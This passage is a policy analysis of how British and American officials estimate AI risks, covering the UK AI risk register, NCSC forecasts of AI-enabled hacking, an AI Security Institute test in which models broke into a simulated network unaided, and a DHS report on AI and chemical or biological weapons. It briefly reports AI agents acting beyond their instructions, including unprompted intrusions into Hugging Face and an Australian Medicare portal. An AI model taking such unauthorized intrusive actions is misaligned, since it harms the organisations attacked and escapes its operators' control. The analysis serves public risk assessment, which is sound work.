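The AI risk register may contain the estimates that the Chronic Risks Analysis lacks, but most of what is known about it comes from ministers' short answers to parliamentary questions. In autumn 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, to develop and maintain the register. Feryal Clark, then a minister there, said in September 2024 that the register identified individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and helped the government to "reduce their impact and likelihood". Her wording suggests that officials judge the impact and likelihood of each risk, but it does not show whether they use percentages, scores or phrases.

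The team works somewhat like the officials who run the national register. Saqib Bhatti, a minister in the previous government, said in February 2024 that it assesses the risks centrally, monitors them and finds an owner for each one elsewhere in government. It also collects information from other departments. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log AI risks and share them with the team. The toolkit is mainly about AI that departments build or use, so those logs are likely to contain more about faulty systems than about attackers.

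Members of Parliament asked about the register in early 2024. One asked what the criteria were for recording a risk, and Bhatti replied that the team would look at factors that cut across many risks, such as what models can do. Another asked whether the department had a deadline for acting on a risk once it was registered, and Bhatti said the right plan depended on the risk. A third asked how many risks officials had identified and how many were on the register. The reply, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, gave no number but said that the government had promised in a white paper to publish the register and would begin in spring 2024.

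Spring passed, and a general election in July brought in a new government. In December 2024 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it still intended to introduce the register. Lord Vallance, a science minister, answered that the register already existed and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on its understanding of AI risks. He did not say whether the promise to publish the register still stood.

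Ministers were no more forthcoming when later asked about the government's wider assessment of AI. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd was asked whether the government had assessed the risk to national security from superintelligent AI. She did not say yes or no, but described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, answered a question about its assessment of advanced AI without giving any findings, and ended by saying that the government would "remain vigilant". A minister had used the same sentence in the Lords in January, according to Westminster Brief. Narayan also referred questioners to the Institute's work, including an assessment it had recently published. Getting more from the Institute than its published work can be slow. In September 2026 a committee complained,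 in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

The most informative answer came from Jarvis in February 2026, in response to the question about loss of control. He disclosed that the AI risk register already included such scenarios and said it covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including defence. He also pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose AI entry does not discuss loss of control. Officials have therefore recorded these scenarios, but the public can't see how likely officials consider them or how much damage they expect.

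None of these answers explains why the register is still unpublished. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed account of how AI could help someone make a nerve agent might also help an attacker. But the government publishes a version of the National Security Risk Assessment despite the same difficulty, and it could publish a similar version of this register. The public would learn more about AI-enabled misuse from even a list of risk titles and likelihood bands than from the whole Chronic Risks Analysis.

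It is also unclear who is now in charge of the AI risk register. By September 2026 Narayan had become Minister for AI, with posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office runs the national register, so the move could make it easier to bring AI scenarios into the main assessment, but the government has not announced that it will do this.

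### Preparing for an incident that no register scores

The government has since begun to plan for one kind of AI emergency, major incidents involving AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to such incidents. This capability doesn't exist yet. He described the work as "first steps" and said that officials were developing plans with the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. They want to be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

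Narayan also said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The changes might require organisations to identify and report near misses, and would help investigators learn from AI incidents. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the bill would be amended, but Narayan had promised only to consider proposals.

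Near-miss reports could help risk assessment considerably, because they would show how often agents do something dangerous without causing a disaster. Officials have little other evidence for estimating likelihood. The government has not settled the details that will determine whether the reports are useful. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that much would depend on which organisations the rules cover and how they define an incident. She added that companies also need to monitor their agents, noting that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to be discovered.

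A major incident involving AI agents would be an acute risk under the government's own definition, and the government is treating it as one in practice by preparing a response. But the public documents still formally classify AI as a chronic risk. To add an acute entry, officials would have to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, choose an owner and estimate a probability, and the October announcements include none of these. It is reasonable to start with plans, since they can be useful without a probability, but a minister deciding how much to spend on the new capability can't yet compare the incident with a flood or a pandemic.

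An entry would also fit awkwardly into the existing method. Narayan described agents that behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions, which makes the incident an accident. Officials would therefore assess it over five years instead of two, although AI agents are changing at least as fast as any terrorist group. The probability would depend heavily on how often safeguards fail, and the evidence on that is poor, so any estimate would need a wide range. The AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister in late November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

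If a criminal had told the agent to break in, the same incident would be misuse and would probably belong under one of the existing cyber entries. Responders might not know for days whether a criminal had directed it. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, The Straits Times reported. That was an acute event, and the current register could record it only as a cyber attack.

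## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three assessments of how AI helps people break into computer systems. Officials repeated the first assessment's "almost certainly" in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Because NCSC analysts use the official probability yardstick whenever they make a judgement or prediction, these assessments are the clearest official British forecasts of AI-enabled misuse.

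### The main judgements and their probabilities

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second report, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. It accompanied an annual review and a public warning, *Cyber chief* (2026), that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

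The table gives the main judgements. Those from November 2026 come from *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), which is the annual review's chapter on AI, and from two news reports, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

| Published | Judgement | Phrase | Range | Attached to |
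|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certainly | 95% to under 100% | Trend |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | 80–90% | Capability |
| January 2024 | Easier access to victims' systems adds to the global ransomware threat | Likely | 55–75% | Trend |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% | Capability |
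| May 2025 | AI makes parts of hacking more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | 95% to under 100% | Trend |
| May 2025 | More states and groups gain AI tools for hacking | Highly likely | 80–90% | Capability |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Vulnerability |
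| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% | Capability |
| May 2025 | All defenders have access to AI | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Defenders' capability |
| November 2026 | AI multiplies attackers' effectiveness | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Capability |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80–90% | Trend |
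| November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% | Event, no size given |
| November 2026 | AI fundamentally changes attackers' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% | Motive |

Only one of the thirteen judgements, the one on ransomware, is about attacks occurring. Most of the others are forecasts of a capability or a trend, meaning that attackers will be able to do something new, or will do more of what they already do, or do it better. To forecast an event, an analyst has to specify a kind of attack and a period, and also a minimum size if the forecast is for planning.

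In the invented attack on a water company, AI raised an attempt's chance of success from 30% to 40%. An analyst could write that AI had "almost certainly" made the attackers more effective, but this would be equally true if the chance had risen to 31% or 90%. The phrase expresses how sure the analyst is that the threat has grown, not how much it has grown. Analysts can be sure of the direction of a change fairly easily, which helps explain why five of the seven probability phrases in the NCSC's key judgements of May 2025 are "almost certainly".

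Some of the judgements also hold only if a stated condition is met. In 2024 the analysts assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning systems advanced enough to transform society. In 2025 they based the "realistic possibility" about critical systems on the assumption that defences lag or stay as they are. If that assumption had a 60% chance of being true, and AI made critical systems no more vulnerable otherwise, the overall probability would be 24–30%, close to "unlikely", the next phrase down on the yardstick.

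### The ransomware forecast and how the NCSC publicised it

The ransomware judgement is the closest the NCSC has come to forecasting an AI-enabled event. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. The forecast would be hard to score because it might cover anything from an attack that locked a few office computers at one hospital to one that cut power to a city. "AI-powered malware" could also mean either software that AI wrote or software that uses AI while it runs, and investigators can't always tell who or what wrote a program.

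The deadline is also unclear. "By 2028" could mean the start of that year, about 14 months after the warning, or the end of it, about 26 months after. If the probability is 85%, the middle of the range, the first reading implies an 80% chance per year and the second implies 58%. The NCSC's phrase "within two years" suggests a date closer to the second.

The NCSC's publicity has been less careful with probabilities than its assessments. In May 2025 its analysts wrote that "there is a risk" that AI developers would put fast releases ahead of security, but the press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, said they would "almost certainly" do so. Tech Monitor understated a different judgement by changing "almost certainly" (at least 95%) to "likely" (55–75%).

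In its November 2026 headline, the NCSC described the country as "facing" AI-powered attacks, omitting the 10–20% chance that the forecast ransomware attack does not happen. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That may have been the most alarming line of the launch, but "real prospect" isn't a term on the probability yardstick, so it has no percentage.

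### What "uplift" means for different attackers

In 2024 the NCSC also estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over two years at each stage of an attack.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
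| Deceiving people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Making tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's uplift scale runs from "minimal" to "moderate" to "uplift" to "significant", which is easy to misread because "uplift" with no adjective ranks above "moderate uplift". The steps have no units. One entry, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives a likelihood, while the others give an amount.

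Each rating measures how much a group improves from its own starting point. Novices got the highest rating in the table, although the analysts thought highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. If AI raised a novice's chance of breaking into a well-defended company from 1% to 5%, and a state's from 60% to 65%, the novice would have improved more relative to its starting point, but the state would still be far more dangerous.

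A large uplift at one stage may also do little to raise an attack's overall chance of success. If an attack has five stages and the chance of getting through each is 50%, it succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising the chance at one stage to 90% increases that to only about 6%. The owner of a risk in the national register needs to know the overall chance for the attackers able to cause the worst harm, but can't calculate it from the table.

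The 2025 assessment had no such table. It predicted that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The NCSC's judgement that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack has held up best. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception, according to Constantin's account of the annual review. Even some attacks that sound futuristic didn't need AI. Hackers who raised the temperature in supermarket refrigerators across Europe exploited outdated equipment, Horne explained in *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (Burrows, 2026).

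It is harder to check whether AI has increased the volume and impact of attacks. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that rises in volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But a war or more profitable ransom attacks could cause the same rises, and better defences could hide AI's contribution. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). Those totals cover all attacks, with or without AI.

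Software companies are finding many more flaws in their products, partly with the help of AI. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Nearly three years after the NCSC used its strongest phrase for this forecast, the public evidence for it is still mostly indirect.

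The 2025 judgement that more attackers would gain access to AI tools looks right, at least about the tools' availability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open-weight models.

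The NCSC's most doubtful forecast is that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face, without a criminal directing them. In December, AISI published stronger evidence about what the newest models can do.

### The AI Security Institute's network test

AISI built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy and asked three OpenAI models to break into it without human help. Its earlier test networks contained a planned sequence of weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a design that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find a route the designers did not know about.

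GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" before a model beat it.

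Three conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not apply to the versions the public can use.
- No security team was watching the network. Real defenders might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The test is good evidence that a model has a capability, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. To estimate that, an analyst would need to know how many hostile groups can obtain such a model without safeguards, how many would use it against infrastructure, and how often defenders would catch them. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, attackers could have a comparable model with no effective safeguards between April and July 2027. However, AISI has cautioned that the lag it measured doesn't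 predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

In the 2025 forecast, the analysts put the chance of anyone *developing* fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 at 25–35%. After the test and the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to argue that nobody has done so. The test doesn't show that criminals or hostile states are carrying out such attacks, and in November 2026 the NCSC still expected them to use AI mainly to speed up familiar techniques, as O'Sullivan reported. That expectation is reasonable, but it can no longer be justified by saying that AI is incapable of more.

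In 2025, the NCSC's analysts allowed for error in their forecast by writing that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55–75% chance on their probability scale. The pace of progress also surprised AISI, which estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months by February 2026. Later models exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a two-year forecast, capabilities would grow eightfold at the eight-month rate and 34-fold at the 4.7-month rate.

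The NCSC responded quickly to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The title of its blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), is much stronger than "unlikely".

### Why near-certainty can sit beside a 5–25% score

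The register gives cyber attacks on infrastructure a 5–25% likelihood over two years. The NCSC is almost certain that AI makes attackers more effective, and thinks an AI-powered ransomware attack on infrastructure is 80–90% likely over a similar period. These figures are compatible because the register's score is for a reasonable worst-case scenario, and most attacks on infrastructure are far less severe.

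Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. At that rate, there would be 960 over two years. Assuming the incidents are independent, an 85% chance of at least one ransomware attack using AI-powered malware in that period would require about one in 500 incidents to be such an attack.

Now suppose that one incident in 8,000 turns into the register's worst case. The chance of at least one over two years is 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^960, or about 11%. The one-in-8,000 figure is invented, but it shows what AI could do to the score:

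| Effect of AI | Chance of the worst case over two years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 4 |
| Twice as many incidents | 21% | 4 |
| Three times as many incidents | 30% | 5 |
| Twice as many incidents, each twice as likely to become severe | 38% | 5 |

In the last three rows, the NCSC would be right that AI had increased the volume of attacks, but the score changes in only two of them. A near-certain judgement about the trend therefore can't establish whether the correct score is 4 or 5.

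Real incidents aren't independent, and many aren't attempts to cause damage. Horne traced three-quarters of recent attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states, which often want secrets or access they can use later. Attempts to cause serious damage can also fail. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid, and Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked.

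To decide whether AI should change the score for an attack on the electricity system, the owner of that risk would need to estimate how many more serious attempts AI will cause and how many of them will end in a long power cut.

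## The US homeland security report on AI and CBRN threats, and the annual threat assessments

British officials have published only a few sentences on how AI could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, while the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published a separate report on the subject. DHS finished the report, which President Joe Biden had ordered, in April 2024 and released it that June. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress has since closed the office that wrote the report.

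### What Biden ordered

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, particularly biological weapons, and to consider how AI could help counter those threats (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary's report had to assess which types of AI model might present CBRN risks to the United States and recommend ways to regulate or oversee how developers train, deploy and publish them. The order did not require a probability, an estimate of deaths or costs, or a ranking of the dangers.

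Soon after the order came out, analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to evaluate biological risk with and without AI tools. The difference between the two is uplift, and estimating it requires some idea of the risk without AI. The analysts added that existing rules on dangerous biological research don't adequately define how much risk is cause for concern, so DHS had no agreed standard to use.

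The deadlines made measurement even harder. Biden gave the Department of Energy 270 days to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce information that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but DHS had to deliver its report three months before those tools were due.

The order also required developers of the largest models to report to the government any results from testing whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. These results could have supplied evidence later. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

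### How the office worked

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, part of DHS, which provided training and detection equipment, wrote the report. It did the analysis with CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024). MeriTalk reported that the 24-page document became public on 21 June. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* says that presidential advisers had apparently suggested releasing it.

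As Biden had required, officials consulted the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and outside organisations that test AI models. Press accounts mention no experiments or statistical model, so the findings seem to rest on expert judgement.

Officials looked at two broad kinds of AI. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, could help an attacker gather information and plan. Specialised tools, which scientists use to design biological molecules or work out how to make chemicals, could help someone with more expertise produce something new. On a risk register, language models would mainly raise the likelihood of an attack, because more people could attempt one, while specialised tools could also raise its impact.

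The report's remit covered all four types of weapon, but officials concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told Nover that AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, and that some models already contained relevant information from those fields. She added that the Department of Energy, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a separate classified report. Callahan made clear that the focus reflected how mature AI was in each field, so it is not a ranking of the four dangers.

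### Lower barriers and weak regulation

The report's main finding was that publicly available AI tools could lower the barriers for people seeking to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. In the passage closest to an estimate, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office wrote that the spread of better AI tools "may lead to significant changes in the landscape of threats" over time, including in the likelihood of a successful CBRN attack. It also wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

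"May" is not on the American probability yardstick, so neither sentence can be converted to a percentage. The second sounds more alarming than the British judgement of 2023 that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. The two are compatible, because a new kind of risk can be possible and still be less likely than a worse version of an existing one.

The office also described limits on how much AI could help an attacker. Some chemical and biological models of the time often failed, produced false information or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). An attacker would still need a laboratory. Callahan told Nover that she had become "more sanguine" after studying the subject, partly because such a weapon was still physically hard to make and many steps separated an idea from an attack.

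Of these two limits, the unreliability of the models has probably weakened more. The office expected further development to improve their accuracy, and by August 2026 AI companies were reporting increasingly sophisticated biological capabilities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The office also warned that an attacker might get around part of the physical limit by anonymously using some commercial "cloud labs", which let customers run experiments remotely.

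The office wrote that known weaknesses in existing American biological and chemical security rules, and in their enforcement, could combine with AI to make harmful research outcomes more likely, intended or not. FedScoop reported that the country also had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development. Several agencies shared the work, which made it harder to exchange information. AI companies took different approaches to safety, and not all of them had access to people who understood CBRN threats. Callahan told FedScoop that the leading developers wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

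### The recommendations

The office's advice covers almost every stage between a model's training data and a finished weapon:

- **Data.** Set criteria for keeping the most sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases on which developers could train AI.
- **Testing.** Write standard questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Agree on a common framework for outside testers to examine models before release, and for developers to report hazards afterwards.
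- **Release.** Help developers decide which parts of a model's code and weights to publish, and protect the weights from theft. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.)
- **Access.** Check the identity of customers for high-risk tools and services, require extra credentials for some scientific databases, and supervise remotely controlled laboratories more closely.
- **Reporting.** Create a "safe harbor" so that people can report a vulnerability or an accidental discovery without fear of prosecution.
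- **Government.** Agree on what information about AI and CBRN to classify, share threat information with state and local authorities, and train model testers who have passed background checks.

Callahan called the underlying idea "pathway defeat", meaning that defenders should have several chances to stop an attacker, preferably early. Officials would rely on existing laws, such as those on export controls and intellectual property, and on the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House, so she did not initially ask for new powers or regulations. She accepted that protecting people from prosecution might require new rules.

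None of the advice was binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office would look for ways to carry it out through coordination groups and related efforts led by the White House, and would also build AI into its "established threat and risk assessments". The department already had models that compute the probability of a CBRN attack, so adding AI to its assessments could allow it to replace the report's "may" with a numerical estimate.

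### Whether the report needed numbers

The report appears to contain no probability, expected loss or ranking of threats. Several news outlets quoted or summarised it in detail without mentioning any. The office doesn't seem to have explained this in public, though the interview with Nover gives some idea of its thinking. When he asked which of the four threats was most urgent, Callahan said she did not want to "give away too many secrets". She then described every threat from weapons of mass destruction as "low probability, but high impact", which could mean a yearly chance of 2% or of 0.002%.

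Leaving numbers out was reasonable in April 2024. Analysts had no public record of AI-assisted CBRN attacks from which to calculate a rate. The Department of Energy's testing tools weren't due until July, and models were changing so fast that a test of one might reveal little about the next. A weakly supported percentage could easily have overshadowed the rest of the report. Biden had also asked for advice on oversight, and officials don't need to know the chance of an attack to recommend that laboratories check who their customers are.

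The report gives a long list of recommendations without ranking them, so an administration with the money and political support for only three would have to guess which three would reduce the risk most. Some recommendations also depend on a judgement about uplift that the report does not make. For example, setting a threshold for "unacceptably dangerous" answers requires deciding how much help for an attacker is too much. FedScoop said it was not immediately clear what this recommendation would involve.

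Officials could have ranked their recommendations without estimating the chance of an attack. Suppose 40% of capable attackers would need a remote laboratory, and identity checks would stop half of them. The checks would then cut the risk by 20%. Suppose also that 80% would benefit from sensitive data a model had learned in training, but removing the data would stop only 10% of them, because the rest could find it elsewhere. Removing the data would cut the risk by 8%, so the checks should come first.

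These percentages are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. If the checks stopped only a tenth of the attackers who needed a laboratory, they would cut the risk by 4% and the order would reverse. But even a rough attempt would have shown officials what to find out next, which in this example is how well identity checks work. The absolute probability matters for deciding how much to spend on these threats compared with, say, hurricanes. Lack of data was a good reason not to estimate that probability in 2024, but a weaker reason not to rank the recommendations.

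### What happened to the order and the office

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the requirement for developers to report tests of their models related to biological weapons. Those reports might have made later estimates easier.

The office lasted another 15 months. Trump's budget requests for 2026 and 2027 proposed abolishing it, and Congress abolished it in an appropriations law, *Public Law 119–86* (2026), dated 30 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where each part of the office went. The work on CBRN risk and a biosurveillance centre moved to the office of the Secretary of Homeland Security, with $57 million for the two. FEMA got most of the training and the support for local authorities. Research went to the department's science directorate, and radiation scanners went to the border agency.

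Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a commentary on chemical security, approved of two parts of this reorganisation: giving the scanners to the border agency and the training to FEMA. But he expected the work to lose influence within the department because a civil service coordinator would replace the assistant secretary who had led the office. The risk work may also move again, since the administration proposed in its request for 2027 to put it in a new office within CISA.

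In an opinion article for The Hill, Callahan argued that dismantling the office would make a successful attack more likely and save little money. She compared the office to an insurance policy against events that could kill thousands of people and cost trillions of dollars. She gave the size of the potential loss but not its probability, and both are needed to judge whether insurance is worth buying.

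Her comparison allows a rough calculation. The transferred programmes add up to about $370 million. If the event would cost $1 trillion, spending $370 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the event by at least 0.037 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700. This is far below 1%, where the American scale of probability phrases begins, so none of its phrases can be used to judge whether the spending is worthwhile. Congress also moved much of the work instead of ending it, so the real loss is whatever the separate pieces do less well than the whole office did.

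### Who assesses the risk now

DHS doesn't appear to have published a successor to the 2024 report, although Congress had separately ordered a wider assessment of catastrophic risks that includes AI. The risk staff now in the Secretary's office come closest to continuing the report's work. The science directorate is working on a related problem, and its officials said in September 2026 that emerging technologies were forcing the department to rethink how it detects biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

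The White House has lost much of its biosecurity expertise. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported in August 2026 that about 30 people had worked on biosecurity there at the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The administration also broke up units responsible for biological threats in DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These cuts matter for the 2024 report because DHS had planned to carry out the report's recommendations through groups led by the White House.

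The administration has recently shown more interest and has begun a new effort involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks. An official told The Washington Post that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". But Trump had called for a revised policy by August 2025 on screening the customers of companies that sell genetic material, and it had not appeared a year after that deadline.

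The most formal new assessments of AI models are about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an order on AI security that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify. NIST, the federal standards agency, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to their major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not require it to publish its findings.

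The armed forces are at an earlier stage. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda for the Pentagon, drawn up after five workshops with experts on AI safety and CBRN deterrence. Its priorities include better ways to assess risk, which suggests that there was still no settled method two years after the DHS report.

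Several parts of the US government each handle part of the problem, but none seems to have public responsibility for all of it. Classified estimates may exist, and the Department of Energy's 2024 report was classified from the start.

### The Homeland Threat Assessment

DHS also prepares a yearly Homeland Threat Assessment, which would be a natural place to update the 2024 findings. A draft of the 2026 edition leaked before DHS had released it. *Leaked Doc*, by the journalist Klippenstein, describes the draft, which has sections on the border and immigration, critical infrastructure, economic security and public safety. Officials were considerably concerned about mass-casualty attacks and targeted violence, and expected domestic violent extremists to remain the most active terrorist attackers and plotters.

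Klippenstein's account mentions cyber threats and the theft of technology but not AI. He was writing mainly about domestic terrorism and may have left AI out, so its absence from his account is weak evidence that the full document doesn't mention it. The judgement about extremists begins "we expect", which is no easier to convert to a probability than "may" because the yardstick doesn't include it.

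In an earlier edition, officials did name domestic extremists and criminals as the most likely to attempt a CBRN attack, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. Such people generally have less money and expertise than a state, so they would gain most from the lower barriers described in the 2024 report. But this ranking doesn't give the probability of an attack, so it could stay the same even if the chance of an attack by extremists rose from 0.01% to 0.1% a year.

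### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The American intelligence agencies published their latest Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026 (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). It deals mainly with threats over the coming year. Its section on AI is largely about the supply of advanced chips and competition with China, which the agencies expect to try to overtake the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. They cover misuse in part of one sentence, where they write that AI could aid the design of weapons and influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. They list these among the military applications of AI, so they may have had armies in mind more than terrorists or criminals.

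The table converts the judgements closest to AI-enabled misuse, using the percentages in Directive 203.

| Judgement | Phrase | American range | Mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states and ransomware groups continue malicious cyber activity | Almost certainly | 95–99% | No |
| Adversary states maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes | Probably | 55–80% | No |
| China, North Korea and Russia are able to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins | Probably | 55–80% | No |
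| Advances in biotechnology lead to novel biological threats | Could | None | No |
| AI aids weapons design or influences cyber operations | Has the potential to | None | Yes |

The agencies used the yardstick for what adversaries already do or have, and vaguer words for what technology might change. This is understandable, since an agency can collect intelligence on a weapons programme but not on an attack that nobody has yet planned. As a result, though, the only judgement in the table that mentions AI has no percentage. Britain's NCSC, by contrast, did apply its yardstick to AI-enabled hacking.

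The percentages in the table also need some caution. In the same assessment, the agencies wrote that Russia "probably" will keep to the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its war in Ukraine changes significantly. By the table's percentages, this leaves a 20–45% chance that Russia abandons the norm even without such a change. If the agencies had meant that, they would surely have put it at the front of the document. More likely, they used "probably" in its everyday sense, to mean that they expected Russia to keep to the norm.

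In the section on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies discussed the programmes of Russia, China, North Korea and other states, but did not consider whether a small group could now make a biological weapon that was previously beyond its ability. In the section on terrorism, they judged that the most likely attack on American soil would come from a lone offender already living in the country, and cited a vehicle attack and an attack on a public gathering. Neither section addresses the central concern of the 2024 DHS report, that AI could give such a person access to more destructive methods.

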